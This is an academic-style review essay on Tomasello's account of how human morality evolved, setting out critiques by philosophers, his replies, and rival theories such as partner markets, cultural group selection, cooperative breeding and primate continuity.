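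The philosopher Philip Pettit (2018), in *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality*, raises a similar doubt. He finds the story of how our ancestors came to collaborate plausible, even compelling, but questions whether it explains why they began to think in terms of respect, desert and commitment. According to Tomasello's summary, Pettit breaks the account into 32 steps and argues that it would run much the same without the moral notions that appear at several of them. In the antelope hunt, for instance, the chaser need not think that the spearer deserves half. He need only expect that the spearer will stay at home next time unless given half. Pettit suspects that we read our own way of thinking back into early humans.

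Pettit sharpened the point in his comment on the 2020 article by offering Tomasello a choice between two models of acting together. In Michael Bratman's model, each hunter intends that they hunt together, their plans are compatible, and all of this is common knowledge. The spearer can then reason that he has to stay in the thicket if they are to catch the antelope, without thinking that he owes this to the chaser. In Gilbert's model, the hunters are jointly committed from the start, so they already have the notion of holding someone responsible. Pettit concludes that Tomasello cannot derive obligation from Bratman's model, and that if he adopts Gilbert's, he assumes what he set out to explain.

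Bratman reached a related conclusion. Two people can play together spontaneously without owing each other anything, as Tomasello's own evidence from children suggests. Obligation appears when they assure each other that they will carry on. But people can also give assurances without doing anything together, for example when they are lying. Obligation may therefore come from the assurance, as it does in something like promising, and collaboration may only be its most common setting.

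In *A Natural History of Human Morality*, Tomasello argues that strategic trust, a guess about the partner's motives, is too weak for risky hunts, and that partners needed to feel that they "truly owe it to one another". In a Stag Hunt where a stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, a partner who stays 70 per cent of the time makes the stag worth only 2.8 on average, so the hare is the better choice. If a sense of obligation raises the figure to 90 per cent, the stag is worth 3.6 on average and the hunt goes ahead. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in a review of the book, grants that this deeper trust would have been useful but asks why evolution would have produced it in this way.

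Birch objects that stronger affection would raise the figure just as well. Natural selection could have increased the release of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, during joint activities. This would have been simpler than giving creatures that could already trust each other a new capacity for judging what they ought to do. He adds that virtually every evolutionary account of such judgement has the same difficulty, including those that explain it as a way to avoid punishment.

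Equal sharing does not require a belief about what anyone deserves, either. *Bending toward Justice*, Stanford's (2017) review of Tomasello's book, cites work by Skyrms, Ken Binmore and J. McKenzie Alexander, who use game theory to study how fairness evolves. In a simple game of this type, two hunters divide ten pieces of meat. Each claims a number of pieces. If the claims add up to ten or less, each gets what he claimed, and otherwise they fight and get nothing. If everyone else claims five, a hunter who claims six gets nothing and one who claims four gets only four. Claiming five is therefore the best policy, and the habit can persist even if nobody has any idea of what they deserve. However, a custom of unequal shares can also be stable, because if one hunter always insists on seven, the other does best to claim three.

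### Tomasello's replies

In his 2018 response, Tomasello rejected Pettit's own explanation of how moral notions arose. Pettit had suggested that older people taught younger ones how to behave and gave their instructions extra weight by saying what one "ought" to do. Tomasello answered, following the psychologist Jean Piaget, that instructions from someone more powerful produce only obedience. A child who hears "ought" as more than an order must already understand what an impersonal standard is, and that understanding has to develop between equals, because neither can force the other. This is a strong criticism of Pettit, but two equals who cannot force each other might simply bargain without developing any such understanding.

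Tomasello also argued that early humans may have had moral notions even if we can describe their cooperation without them. That is true, but it shows only that his hypothesis is compatible with the origin of morality, not that it explains it. To explain it, he appealed to cooperative rationality, the idea that when people cannot live without partners, it makes sense to help them, keep commitments and share fairly. Yet one reason he gave for sharing fairly is that a hunter depends on others to choose him again, which would also give a hunter who cared only about his own interests a good reason to share.

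Tomasello made a larger concession to Darwall and Roughley, agreeing that two people alone cannot supply standards with real authority, since they can dissolve their commitment whenever they like and nobody else can settle their disputes. He therefore added the pool of other possible partners to his account. If the chaser and spearer quarrel, both know that the others would side with whoever kept the commitment. Roughley's own solution was an actual onlooker, whose point of view the partners could adopt. Tomasello acknowledged that he may have exaggerated how moral this first step was, and he now says it contains only the seeds of a full human morality. The amendment gives the partners an outside reference point, but it also brings the account closer to the rival explanation, because a hunter worried about his reputation would also consider the opinion of possible partners.

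His 2020 reply distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Tomasello says that concern about what "they" will think of me is strategic, and he associates it with shame. Guilt is about what "we" think, and that includes me because I agree with the standard I have broken. He calls concern for reputation a key starting point but says it is not enough, because it would not explain why someone feels guilty in private or thinks that an apology is due.

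Tomasello responded to Pettit's choice between two models by arguing that commitments come in degrees. Partners might begin with the practical cooperation that Bratman describes, then exchange looks that show each is counting on the other, and finally make explicit promises. A guest who tells an acquaintance that he will come to a party of thirty is only weakly committed, because the host hardly depends on him. This account describes well how obligations vary in strength, but it does less to explain where they come from, since a prudent hunter's confidence in his partner would also grow with each look and promise.

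The difference between evolutionary causes and personal motives helps Tomasello here. Natural selection may have favoured a sense of obligation because it improved people's reputations, even though the people who had it were not thinking about their reputations. Prudence and obligation differ most clearly when nobody is watching. A prudent spearer who slipped away unseen would feel relieved, whereas one with a sense of obligation would feel guilty. Since people do feel guilty about things that nobody else will discover, prudence is a poor description of their motives today. It is still uncertain why selection produced this motive instead of more careful prudence. Early humans may have been able to tell sincere partners from calculating ones and preferred the sincere, but the account would need evidence of this ability.

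### Obligations that do not come from cooperation

Some obligations seem to involve no joint project. Parents have a duty to look after their children, and the psychologist Julia Marshall pointed out in her comment on the 2020 article that this remains true even if severe brain damage means a child will never be able to collaborate. She and her colleagues told children aged five to ten in the United States, India, Germany, Japan and Uganda stories about a child who was hungry or had been hurt. Nobody in the stories had agreed to anything or was working towards a shared goal. Children of every age tested, in all five countries, said the parent had to help, and so did adults.

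Tomasello replied that by the age of five, children know what their culture expects of parents. Nearly all mammal mothers care for their young, but he sees no sign that other mammals have a notion of obligation. He predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not think that parents have special obligations to their children, while Marshall suspects that toddlers would. A test could settle which kind of obligation children understand first. Even if Tomasello is right, a parent's obligation would rest on a role that the group recognises, so collaboration between partners could explain it only indirectly.

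Another difficulty is that people can feel obligated toward strangers with whom they have neither collaborated nor made an agreement. The psychologist David Dunning and two colleagues gave participants 5 dollars, which they could keep or hand to someone they would never meet. If they handed it over, it became 20 dollars, and the stranger could keep everything or return 10. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 40 to 50 per cent, which makes handing it over worth only 4 to 5 dollars. Clear majorities handed it over anyway, and on average they described this as something they should do more than something they wanted to do.

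Tomasello attributes this to the trust and solidarity that people feel towards members of their group, including strangers. He thinks that obligation extends only to members of the moral community. He suggests that we might pity invading Martians, but doubts that we would owe them an apology for failing to cooperate. He also allows that some people include animals, or all of humanity, in their moral community. This flexibility makes the theory difficult to refute, because any obligation to an outsider can be taken as a sign that the person now sees the outsider as one of "us". To test the theory, researchers would have to establish whom people count as part of their group before asking whom they feel obliged to.

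## From partners to group norms, in prehistory and in childhood

A partner's obligations apply only within the partnership. The chaser can protest when the spearer abandons their hunt, but he has no standing to object to how two men he has never met divide their meat. But people today judge such cases, and they feel bound by rules that existed before they were born. Tomasello's second step is meant to explain how morality came to cover a whole group.

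### Larger groups and familiar customs

In Tomasello's account, foraging in small parties worked until about 150,000 years ago, when population growth and competition between groups disrupted it. Vaish and Tomasello (2022), in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, date the change slightly earlier, to "a couple of hundred thousand years ago". As a group grew, it tended to split into bands that still belonged to one people. Its members now met strangers from their own group and might have to hunt or fight alongside them.

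This made cooperation harder in two ways. A hunter could judge his old partners from experience, but he could not tell whether a stranger knew how to hunt or would share the catch. Free riding also became easier, because the group needed each person less and it was harder to find out who had behaved badly.

Tomasello and colleagues propose that people solved the first problem by looking at customs. Someone who talks, cooks and nets fish the way I do probably grew up among my people and learned the same skills. Others judge me the same way, so I have good reason to do things as everyone else does. Parents had to teach their children the usual methods, because a person who failed to show that he belonged might not survive. Teaching and conformity also preserved useful inventions, so each generation could build on the last, which Tomasello calls the ratchet effect.

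Chimpanzees and orangutans also learn habits from one another, and these can last for generations. But with a human convention, everyone expects everyone else to follow it, knows that the others expect this too, and understands that they could all have done it differently. Two strangers who share a convention for net fishing can start work at once. Tomasello calls the underlying ability "collective intentionality". It extends the shared goal of two hunters to an entire people, whose survival becomes a joint project. One sign of it is that people feel proud or ashamed of what another member of their group has done, as if they had done it themselves.

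Apes seem to lack this attitude. Apes that have solved a task tend to keep their own solution after seeing a different one, whereas children tend to switch. Chimpanzees attack strangers at the borders of their range but, as far as Tomasello and colleagues know, do not react to another group's customs or appearance.

Sterelny agrees that humans became group-minded but disputes the cause. In his comment on the 2012 article, he dated the change to perhaps 75,000 years ago, when symbolic objects and regional styles were established in the archaeological record. He argued that only much later, when people began to farm and settle down, did groups become large enough to make cooperation with strangers a real problem. He thought competition between groups intensified at the same time, and he saw no good evidence that it had been cutthroat before. If he is right, large groups and intense competition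 came too late to have made people group-minded.

Tomasello and colleagues replied with estimates of group size based on brain anatomy. Monkeys and apes with a relatively large neocortex tend to live in larger communities. Extended to fossils, this pattern suggests that groups were approaching a critical size in *Homo heidelbergensis*, between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago. They also allow that the two pressures may have come at different times. Shared habits might first have helped people choose partners within a growing group, and conflict might later have turned those habits into marks that set groups apart.

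These estimates are weak support, because people in a larger community do not necessarily have to cooperate with strangers. They also place the pressure for group unity in the same species, and much of the same period, as the first step, so the two steps may have overlapped far more than the simple sequence suggests.

### How partners' judgements became norms

People still needed a way to control free riders they hardly knew. Suppose two people go to collect honey, and one smokes out the bees so badly that both go home with nothing, so her partner complains. If everyone in the group knows how to do the job properly, anyone can make the same complaint about anyone else, including people they have never worked with. Tomasello and colleagues describe social norms as standardised versions of the judgements that partners had long made about each other.

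People have practical reasons to obey such norms. Those who ignore the group's methods cannot easily take part in its activities. Others may shun or punish them, or take the breach as a sign of contempt for the group and treat them as dangerous. A prudent visitor would have the same reasons to obey, but Tomasello adds that members also regard the norms as legitimate. They identify with the people they believe made the rules for everyone's good, and so feel as if they had helped make rules much older than themselves.

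Norms are also more general than a partner's complaint, because they refer to a standard that everybody in the group knows, such as how to smoke out bees. Whoever enforces them speaks for the group, or even for its gods, and must accept the same criticism in turn, as partners do. In Tomasello and colleagues' account, people who do not share the relevant knowledge, such as young children and members of other groups, are exempt.

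It is less obvious why anyone would enforce a norm. Confronting a thief is risky, so everyone would rather someone else did it. The group could punish those who look the other way, but then somebody would have to punish those who didn't punish them, and so on without end. Tomasello and colleagues cite a model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people punish as a group, so that each of them may lose almost nothing by taking part. They also suggest that people punish thieves but merely avoid those who tolerate theft. People lose little by avoiding someone if other partners are easy to find, which is more likely in a large group than in the small ones of the first step.

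Agreement across a group can also create new positions. A leader can become a chief, who may declare war but has to consult the elders first. He has these powers only because everyone accepts that he does.

### Moral norms, guilt and reasons

Many norms have little to do with morality. A guest who wears the wrong clothes to a wedding breaks a rule without hurting anyone. For Tomasello, norms are moral when they involve the feelings of sympathy and fairness that people already had from the first step. Vaish and Tomasello explain that a convention rests on conformity alone, while a moral norm also rests on people's aversion to harm and inequality. They therefore expect conventions to vary widely between cultures and moral norms to vary less, although cultures differ over exactly what is fair.

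Group-level morality thus gives older motives a new authority. The spearer used to owe the chaser half the antelope because they had caught it together. Under group-level morality, sharing is the expected practice, and members of the group regard it as simply right. Tomasello puts "objective" in quotation marks when he describes this morality, because he is explaining how norms appear to the people who hold them, not trying to prove that any of them are true.

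Guilt changes in the same way. Someone who takes honey that others need may enjoy eating it and still feel guilty. Tomasello and colleagues infer that she is judging herself on the group's behalf, since her own desire for the honey has not changed. Her guilt makes her less likely to steal again. If others notice it, they can see that she knows and accepts the norm, so they have less reason to punish her. Vaish and Tomasello report that five-year-olds already prefer wrongdoers who show remorse, and give more to them than to those who don't. Someone who faked guilt convincingly might be treated just as well.

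A person who has broken a norm may be able to justify doing so. In Tomasello's example, someone neglects his duties to save his drowning child. He can defend himself by appealing to a value that his critics share, since they too would put the child first, but not by saying that he felt like it. If he ignores their criticism, he places himself outside the group's values and risks exclusion. Tomasello thinks that people internalised these justifications along with the norms and came to govern themselves by reasons that others would accept. Members can also argue against a norm in the same way, by showing that it conflicts with something else they all value.

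### The problem of harmful norms

Norms can, in principle, make people do almost anything, including things that damage their own group. Tomasello and colleagues take this problem from earlier work by Boyd. A simple example shows how it arises. Suppose that a norm requires every family to destroy some of its food. Obeying costs a family 2, and the others will impose a loss of 5 on any family that refuses. Each family does better to obey, although all of them would be better off without the norm. More generally, obeying pays whenever

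c < p

where c is the cost of obeying and p is the expected cost of punishment. Whether the norm benefits anyone makes no difference to the calculation.

Tomasello and colleagues answer that this is a problem only if norms arose independently of existing social relationships. The people who first developed norms already depended on one another and judged their partners for taking too much food or doing too little work. Norms standardised those judgements, so they could only encourage collaboration and helping and discourage the opposite.

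The reply gives good reason to expect that the first norms supported cooperation, but it does not show that later ones had to. Once people copy what others do and punish nonconformity for its own sake, they can maintain a new rule whatever it requires. In Tomasello's own account, customs serve to identify members, and a painful or wasteful custom can do that as well as a useful one. Institutions also entitle certain people to do things that others would be punished for, and a chief could use such privileges to enrich himself.

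A norm can also support cooperation within a group while permitting cruelty to everyone else. Tomasello calls the distinction between "us", who are rational and moral, and the barbarians, who are neither, "sometimes pernicious". Young children make a similar distinction. The psychologist Marjorie Rhodes introduced three- and four-year-olds to two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members of a group not to harm one another, but thought it less bad for them to harm members of the other group. Their expectations about helping did not differ in this way, which Tomasello takes as evidence that the difference concerns obligation and not just friendliness.

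Three-year-olds object to harm equally whether the offender belongs to their own group or another, so Vaish and Tomasello describe young children as more universalist about harm. According to Tomasello's 2020 article, the victim in that experiment belonged to the children's own group. The result therefore shows that children expect outsiders to follow the norm, but it doesn't show whether they think the norm protects outsiders.

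Two other forces might limit harmful norms. One is cultural group selection, in which groups with damaging norms may lose out to groups with better ones. But this process favours any norm that helps a group compete, which might include raiding neighbouring groups. The other is individual conscience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults had given permission. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) likewise describe children as sometimes challenging norms as well as learning and enforcing them.

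If sympathy and fairness remain partly independent of the group's rules, people can use them to criticise a cruel custom. This is a stronger answer than the argument from origins, and it fits Tomasello's view that these motives are older than norms. On this view, harmful norms can still last a long time, especially when the victims are outsiders or when objecting is dangerous.

### The same order in childhood

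Tomasello finds a similar order in children's development. His 2019 book *Becoming Human* describes three main changes. At about nine months, infants begin to share attention and goals with another person. At about three years, children begin to understand the norms of a group. At about six or seven, they become accountable for the reasons behind what they think and do.

In joint attention, a baby and her father watch a dog together, and each is aware that the other is watching it too. Shared goals develop from simple games. At 14 months, infants can help an adult bounce a block on a trampoline, and they make some effort to get him going again if he stops. On Vaish and Tomasello's account, children have a second-personal morality until about age three, which means they respond only to particular individuals. When an adult tells a toddler "We don't hit other children", she may understand only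 that this adult wants her to stop.

From about three, children protest when someone breaks a rule, often in impersonal terms such as "one can't do that". They also begin to care about groups as such. In some experiments, researchers gave children green T-shirts and told them they belonged to the green group. Four- and five-year-olds in such groups preferred to stay with their group even when that meant losing a game. When another member did something mean, five-year-olds felt they should make amends to the victim. Only a label and a shirt connected the members, so the children's loyalty cannot have depended on knowing one another well.

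Vaish and Tomasello caution against treating these phases as a strict sequence. One-year-olds may already care about norms in some sense, and five-year-olds certainly still care about helping particular people.

The change at six or seven is harder to separate from what comes before. Preschool children already give one another reasons. They try to justify the rule when they explain to a peer why someone has broken a convention, but with a moral rule they just state the offence, apparently assuming that the peer shares the value behind it. Older children may differ mainly in how consistently others expect them to have good reasons. Many societies start formal schooling around this age, so new demands from adults could explain much of the change. The change also has no separate counterpart in prehistory, because the evolutionary account has only two steps.

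### Maturation, adults and peers

Tomasello thinks the timing of these changes depends largely on maturation, and that much of what children learn comes from experience. He calls this combination "maturationally guided learning". Children become ready for a new kind of relationship at roughly the same age, and then learn from having such relationships.

One argument for maturation is that several abilities appear together. *The normative turn in early moral development* (2018) points out that at around age three, children begin to respect joint commitments, treat partners fairly, enforce norms and feel guilty. A single new capacity would explain why these appear at nearly the same time. But adults may also start to expect more of children in all these ways at about that age, and children's growing command of language could contribute.

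Comparisons between cultures offer some further support. Young children share in much the same way across societies, and their behaviour diverges in middle childhood as they learn local norms. Tomasello accepts that cultural differences in moral behaviour before age three would count against his account. Researchers have very little evidence on this, partly because toddlers in many small-scale societies are shy with adults. He also concedes that researchers cannot call the timetable universal while the only detailed evidence across early childhood comes from Western, industrialised societies.

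Adults are infants' main early partners in joint attention, and they later pass on the group's existing knowledge and norms. They often teach in general terms, as in "To open these kinds of things, you must twist them like this", and children apply the lesson to every object of that kind. Children even copy an adult's unnecessary actions. One interpretation is that they take these to be part of how people in their culture do the task.

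Teaching of this kind can explain how children learn what their group's norms are. Tomasello follows Piaget in looking to peers to explain why children regard those norms as legitimate. By about five, small groups of children can make up rules for a new game without an adult's help, and they tell newcomers things like "You have to play it this way."

In another experiment, children protested when someone broke a rule he had agreed to, but not when someone who had never agreed did the same thing. They seemed to understand that agreement creates an obligation. Yet the children who invented their own games also imposed the rules on newcomers who had not helped make them. A norm may therefore begin with agreement and bind people who join later because they are members of the group. Neither experiment shows that playing with peers produced this understanding, because by that age the children had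 lived with adults' rules for years.

Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, places the timetable within a broader theory of how children make decisions. From birth, infants pursue goals and learn what is actually the case. At 9 to 12 months they begin to imagine possibilities and take different perspectives, and they can act jointly with a partner. At three or four they can reflect on their own thinking and act as members of a group. They can then also learn how things objectively must be and what people must do.

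In this version, a child's stage of development limits what she can learn, so a two-year-old might hear "We don't hit" every day and still not understand it as a norm. The theory also connects norms to a wider change in thinking, which could explain why so many moral abilities appear at around three. But Tomasello has to show that children also begin to understand necessity outside morality at about the same age; otherwise "necessity" would only rename the change he wants to explain.

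In a later paper, *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that the evolved ability to act jointly and collectively allowed humans to build distinctive cultural settings, and that their most complex mental and social abilities all develop within these settings. A child's morality would then depend on both an inherited capacity and the society around her. Because almost every child has both, it is hard to separate their effects by observing ordinary development. Comparing children of the same age who have had very different amounts of adult teaching or of play with other children would be more informative.

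## Other accounts of what made humans cooperative

Tomasello traces human morality to foraging with partners. Other researchers start from competition to be chosen as a partner, competition between groups with different customs, the care of infants, or the social life of other primates. Their explanations overlap with his, and some account for facts that his doesn't explain well.

### A market for partners

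In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain fairness as a result of competition for partners. If early humans could choose whom to work with, anyone who offered less than others was left out, and anyone who offered more was exploited. The best policy was to treat others impartially and share costs and benefits equally.

Suppose that any two people fishing with a net catch 10 fish a day, that everyone is equally skilled, and that nobody loses anything by changing partners. Every pair shares equally except one, in which a man keeps 6 fish and gives his partner 4. The partner can go to someone who now gets 5 and offer him 5.5. The new man gains half a fish, and the partner is also better off, with 4.5. The man who kept 6 then has no partner until he offers at least 5. A man who gives away 6 would also do better to switch, because he keeps only 4 and could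 have 5 with someone else. Five each is therefore the only division that nobody can improve on by leaving.

None of these people has promised anything. Each compares what he gets with what he could get elsewhere, so equal sharing requires neither a joint commitment nor a belief that the partners are equally deserving. Baumard and colleagues propose competition for partners as the ultimate explanation of fairness. They do not claim that people actually make these comparisons, so a person may still share equally just because it seems right.

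The theory explains better than Tomasello's why equal shares win out over other customs. In the game of dividing ten pieces of meat, a custom of giving one hunter seven and the other three could last, but a hunter who can leave has a better option than accepting three. Tomasello relies on self-other equivalence instead, so his account faces Darwall's objection.

It also explains why people often think that a better worker should get more. Suppose that two skilled fishers catch 14 fish together, two unskilled ones catch 10, and a mixed pair catches 12. By splitting the catch evenly with an equally skilled partner, the skilled fisher could get 7 fish and the unskilled one 5, so a mixed pair will last only if it divides its catch 7 to 5. Baumard and colleagues find a similar pattern in economic games, where participants consider effort, talent and each person's rights to the goods.

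In practice, changing partners takes time. Let k be the total cost of finding a new partner, in fish, and n the number of days the new partnership would last. Someone who now receives x fish a day gains by leaving when

n × (5 − x) > k

If searching for a new partner means losing 10 fish and the new partnership would last 50 days, a person does better to leave any partner who gives less than 4.8 fish a day. If the new partnership would last only five days, the person does better to stay with a partner who gives as little as 3. The theory therefore works only if early humans could easily reach other partners.

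Henrich and Muthukrishna (2020), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, doubt that this was typical. They think the freedom to change friends, spouses and business partners is characteristic of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In most societies in history, people lived among close kin and had much less choice. Partner choice matters less even in some foraging societies. This is a problem for Tomasello too, although he can also appeal to people's stake in partners they cannot replace.

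Tomasello agrees with much of the market theory, and his article for Scientific American gives partner choice a central role. But in *A Natural History of Human Morality* he writes that individuals of many animal species depend on one another. In his view, the human ability to form a "we" with a partner turned strategic cooperation into "genuine morality".

Markets do exist without morality. T. C. Adam reported in 2010 that cleaner fish, which eat the parasites of larger fish, serve their clients better when the cleaners compete. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, accepts the general approach of Baumard and colleagues but thinks it doesn't fully explain why human morality is so different from what other animals have. He adds that need characteristically overrides merit in human fairness. In the fishing example, a man too ill to hold a net has nothing to offer, so he gets nothing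 from the market. Tomasello's account can explain why a partner would feed him if he is likely to recover, but it does no better than the market account if he will never fish again.

### Competition between groups with different norms

The market theory and Tomasello's first step both describe pressures that could have acted on people anywhere. Henrich and Muthukrishna start from differences in how societies cooperate. Some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while their neighbours downstream cooperate only in house building and communal rituals. In some places cooperation hardly extends beyond a hamlet or an extended family, whereas modern states coordinate millions of people. Most of this growth in scale happened in the past 12,000 years, at different rates on different continents. An inherited psychology shared by all humans cannot explain these differences by itself.

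Their explanation begins with learning from others. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia could not work out how to live there, despite their large brains, because human foragers depend on knowledge accumulated over generations. People prefer to copy those who are successful, prestigious or similar to themselves, and they copy more when a problem is difficult. They learn standards for judging others as well as ways to behave. Once a community shares such standards, it can sustain even a burdensome custom, because anyone who breaks it suffers for doing so.

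Punishment can sustain a useful custom as well as a wasteful one like destroying food. Suppose one village requires each household to spend 2 a year on repairing a dike, which saves every household 5. Another requires each household to spend 2 a year on a ritual that produces nothing. Both villages fine households 5 for refusing, so a household in either village loses more by refusing than by complying. But the custom leaves each household 3 better off in the first village and 2 worse off in the second. Nothing inside the second village pushes it towards repairing dikes instead.

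Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that cultural group selection determines which of these customs spread. The village with the dike may grow faster, defeat the other in war, or be copied by it. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe two other processes that affect which norms last. Powerful people promote norms that benefit themselves, and shocks such as floods and epidemics remove norms that are easily disrupted. Neither process tends to favour norms that benefit the whole group, which is why competition between groups is so important in the theory.

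The same competition takes place at several levels. Families united in a clan can defeat families on their own, and clans united in a tribe can defeat a lone clan. But strong loyalty within a clan can make it harder for clans to cooperate with each other. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe nepotism as cooperation among relatives at the expense of cooperation on a larger scale. Tomasello's account covers only two levels, partners and the cultural group, so it explains less about why loyalty to one group so often undermines loyalty to another.

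In this theory, human minds also adapted genetically to customs that already existed. If people lived under social norms for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, those who recognised and followed the local rules would have avoided sanctions and missed fewer opportunities. Natural selection could then have favoured a readiness to learn norms, which Maciej Chudek and Henrich call a norm psychology.

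An experiment by Bailey House and colleagues, summarised by Henrich and Muthukrishna, supports the idea that people everywhere respond to norms but learn different ones. The 833 children and 255 adults came from eight societies, ranging from Tanzanian hunter-gatherers to residents of Berlin. They could choose two rewards for themselves, or one for themselves and one for an anonymous partner. Before choosing, they watched a video in which an adult from their own community called the equal choice good, called the selfish choice good, or accepted both. Children in all eight societies shifted their choices toward the option the adult recommended. As children grew older, they also behaved more like the adults around them, so their choices differed more between societies.

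Enforcement differs between societies too. In the ultimatum game, more than 70 per cent of non-student American adults rejected an offer of 10 per cent, while 85 per cent of villagers in Fiji accepted it. The Fijians also thought people should give half and made fairly high offers, but they did not think it appropriate to reject a low offer on their own. In a comparison of 33 communities from 15 societies, people in larger communities were much more willing to pay to punish unfairness.

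Fijian villages have another way of dealing with people who break the rules. After repeated violations, a family loses its good standing and with it the village's protection. While one family that had worked on Sundays was away, people stole its cooking pots and crops and burned one of its fields. Villagers would normally have tracked down the culprits, but they did nothing. The people who exploit such a family are usually rivals with old grudges, and nobody admires them for it.

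This arrangement doesn't fit Tomasello's description of an enforcer who speaks for the group, because the thief gets a cooking pot and revenge. Still, the other villagers apply a shared standard when they decide that this family no longer deserves their help, and the thief can act safely only because they agree. The case shows that norms can be enforced without public-spirited punishers, but the villagers' judgement still needs an explanation.

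Tomasello and colleagues reply that cultural group selection explains why particular norms prevailed but assumes the skills and motives people need to create norms. They consider the process critically important, but only after the second step in their account had made humans group-minded. Their reply is strong against a theory that starts with groups that already have norms, but weaker against Henrich and Muthukrishna, who trace the origin of norms to people's ability to learn standards and sanction those who ignore them.

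Whether norms or group-mindedness came first depends largely on what it takes to learn a standard. A villager could copy her neighbours' anger at someone who neglects the dike and still not think of the rule as "ours". If copied anger is enough to sustain the custom, norms could have existed before group-mindedness and helped to produce it. But if customs collapse unless people regard them as shared and legitimate, Tomasello is right that group-mindedness had to come first. The two could also have developed together in small steps, which would make the order very hard to determine.

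### Infants with several carers

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy traces human sociability to mothers' need for help in raising children. Human mothers need this help because they have their next baby before the previous child can feed itself. Unlike an infant ape, a human infant therefore can't count on its mother's full attention. It competes with its siblings, and its survival depends partly on getting other people to care about its welfare. Hrdy argues that selection favoured infants who were good at this, especially where many children died young.

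Hawkes, who put Hrdy's case in her comment on the 2012 article, favours the grandmother hypothesis, which says the help came from older women who no longer had babies of their own and helped to feed their grandchildren. The hypothesis would also explain why women live long after menopause, why human children mature late, and why births are closer together than in other great apes. Hrdy's hypothesis does not depend on grandmothers, because fathers, siblings and others could have provided the help.

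The hypothesis explains infants' eagerness to engage with people more directly than Tomasello's account does. It also explains why some monkeys that are only distantly related to humans are more generous than chimpanzees. Marmosets and tamarins are cooperative breeders: other group members help the parents raise their young. *Social interdependencies* (van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, 2026) reports that, in experiments, primates other than cooperative breeders rarely offer food spontaneously.

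Marmosets also adjust their help to what the young can do. In one experiment, adults readily shared food that young animals could not yet get out of a puzzle, but stopped sharing the same food when it was easy to reach. Parents eventually refuse to share even though their offspring keep begging. Van Schaik and colleagues interpret such conflicts as a clash between what parents and offspring expect of each other, and place the origin of morality in parental care.

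The argument relies on minimal definitions of morality and normativity. Morality is a motivation to help that the animal may experience as an "ought", and normativity is the evaluation of others' behaviour against an expectation. Parents need the motivation to help in order to keep returning to a nest with food. Offspring show normativity when they protest about too little care, and parents show it when they protest about too much begging. Evolution later reused the same mechanisms for bonds between adults. Hormones such as oxytocin help regulate both kinds of relationship, and touch triggers their release, so grooming between adult monkeys may draw on a system that first bound parents to their young.

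A review by Manon Schweinfurth and Josep Call suggests that grooming may play a role. Primates returned help in about 73 per cent of the studies that involved grooming but in 38 per cent of those in which animals exchanged tokens. There were few studies, and the difference was not statistically significant. Grooming partners also spend more time together, which gives them more chances to help each other, although van Schaik and colleagues think this is the less likely explanation.

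An account that starts from parental care is clearly better at explaining parents' duties to their children, which Tomasello's account can explain only indirectly. Van Schaik and colleagues can treat these duties as the oldest obligations, but that depends largely on how they define obligation. A bird that keeps feeding its chicks has a strong motivation to help them, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it feels bound to do so against its own wishes. Tomasello reserves "obligation" for a motive that comes with apology, excuses and a sense of deserved blame, and food-sharing experiments do not test for these.

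Tomasello's main reply to the child-care hypothesis is that shared child care requires less coordination than foraging together. Marmosets and tamarins carry infants, watch for danger and share food, but they can take turns at these tasks. They seldom have to do different things at the same moment for a common purpose. Tomasello and colleagues argue that foraging together required people to form joint goals, understand each other's roles, communicate their plans and share the results, all in the same activity. They doubt that chimpanzees would develop human thinking just by becoming cooperative breeders.

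This is a good argument against shared care as the whole explanation, but shared care may still have come first and made later coordination possible. Tomasello and colleagues accept that it probably gave early humans much of their tolerance and concern for others, and say the two hypotheses "go very well together". Van Schaik and colleagues, in turn, attribute humans' unusual group-wide norms to the interdependence of hunter-gatherers, citing Tomasello's 2012 article. The remaining dispute is whether foraging created moral obligation or extended something that parents and their helpers already had.

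### Morality in other primates

The primatologist Frans de Waal placed the origins of morality earlier still, arguing that its main parts are empathy, reconciliation after fights and the exchange of favours, which humans share with other primates. He opposed what he called "veneer theory", the idea that morality is a thin layer of culture over a selfish animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* uses his phrase "cultural veneer" for a morality artificially imposed on an amoral human nature.

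Van Schaik and Burkart (2017) write that most scientists traditionally held the veneer view, even though Darwin had already outlined the alternative. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Van Schaik and Burkart add that an evolved moral psychology is compatible with large cultural differences in the content of norms, so such differences do not by themselves support the veneer view.

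The studies van Schaik and colleagues review give de Waal's position a good deal of support. Primates are more likely to make up after a fight with an animal they are bonded to, and an animal that has just been groomed is more likely to help its groomer. When a male tries to kill an infant, most of the group typically breaks out in calls that sound like alarm and protest. Male vervet monkeys were kinder to infants when the mother could see them, even if she could not intervene, which suggests some concern for how others judge them. The vervet result counts against Henrich and Muthukrishna's claim that nonhuman primates show no concern for their reputations.

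The continuity thesis explains sympathy with fewer assumptions than Tomasello's account. Under this thesis, the ability to comfort a friend or calm down after a quarrel did not depend on humans first hunting in pairs. The thesis also makes it less surprising that toddlers help people before they know any norms, and that people can have strong moral feelings without being able to give reasons for them. Tomasello partly agrees, since he thinks early humans inherited some tendency to help others and to prefer good partners. He is not a veneer theorist either, because he too holds that morality is part of evolved human nature.

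Tomasello disagrees with de Waal about fairness and obligation. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal reported that monkeys sometimes refused a piece of cucumber when a neighbour got a grape, which looks like resentment of unequal treatment. Researchers have debated the result ever since. Van Schaik and colleagues think the animal is probably protesting bad treatment by the experimenter, with whom it has a relationship. It may not be comparing its share with its neighbour's.

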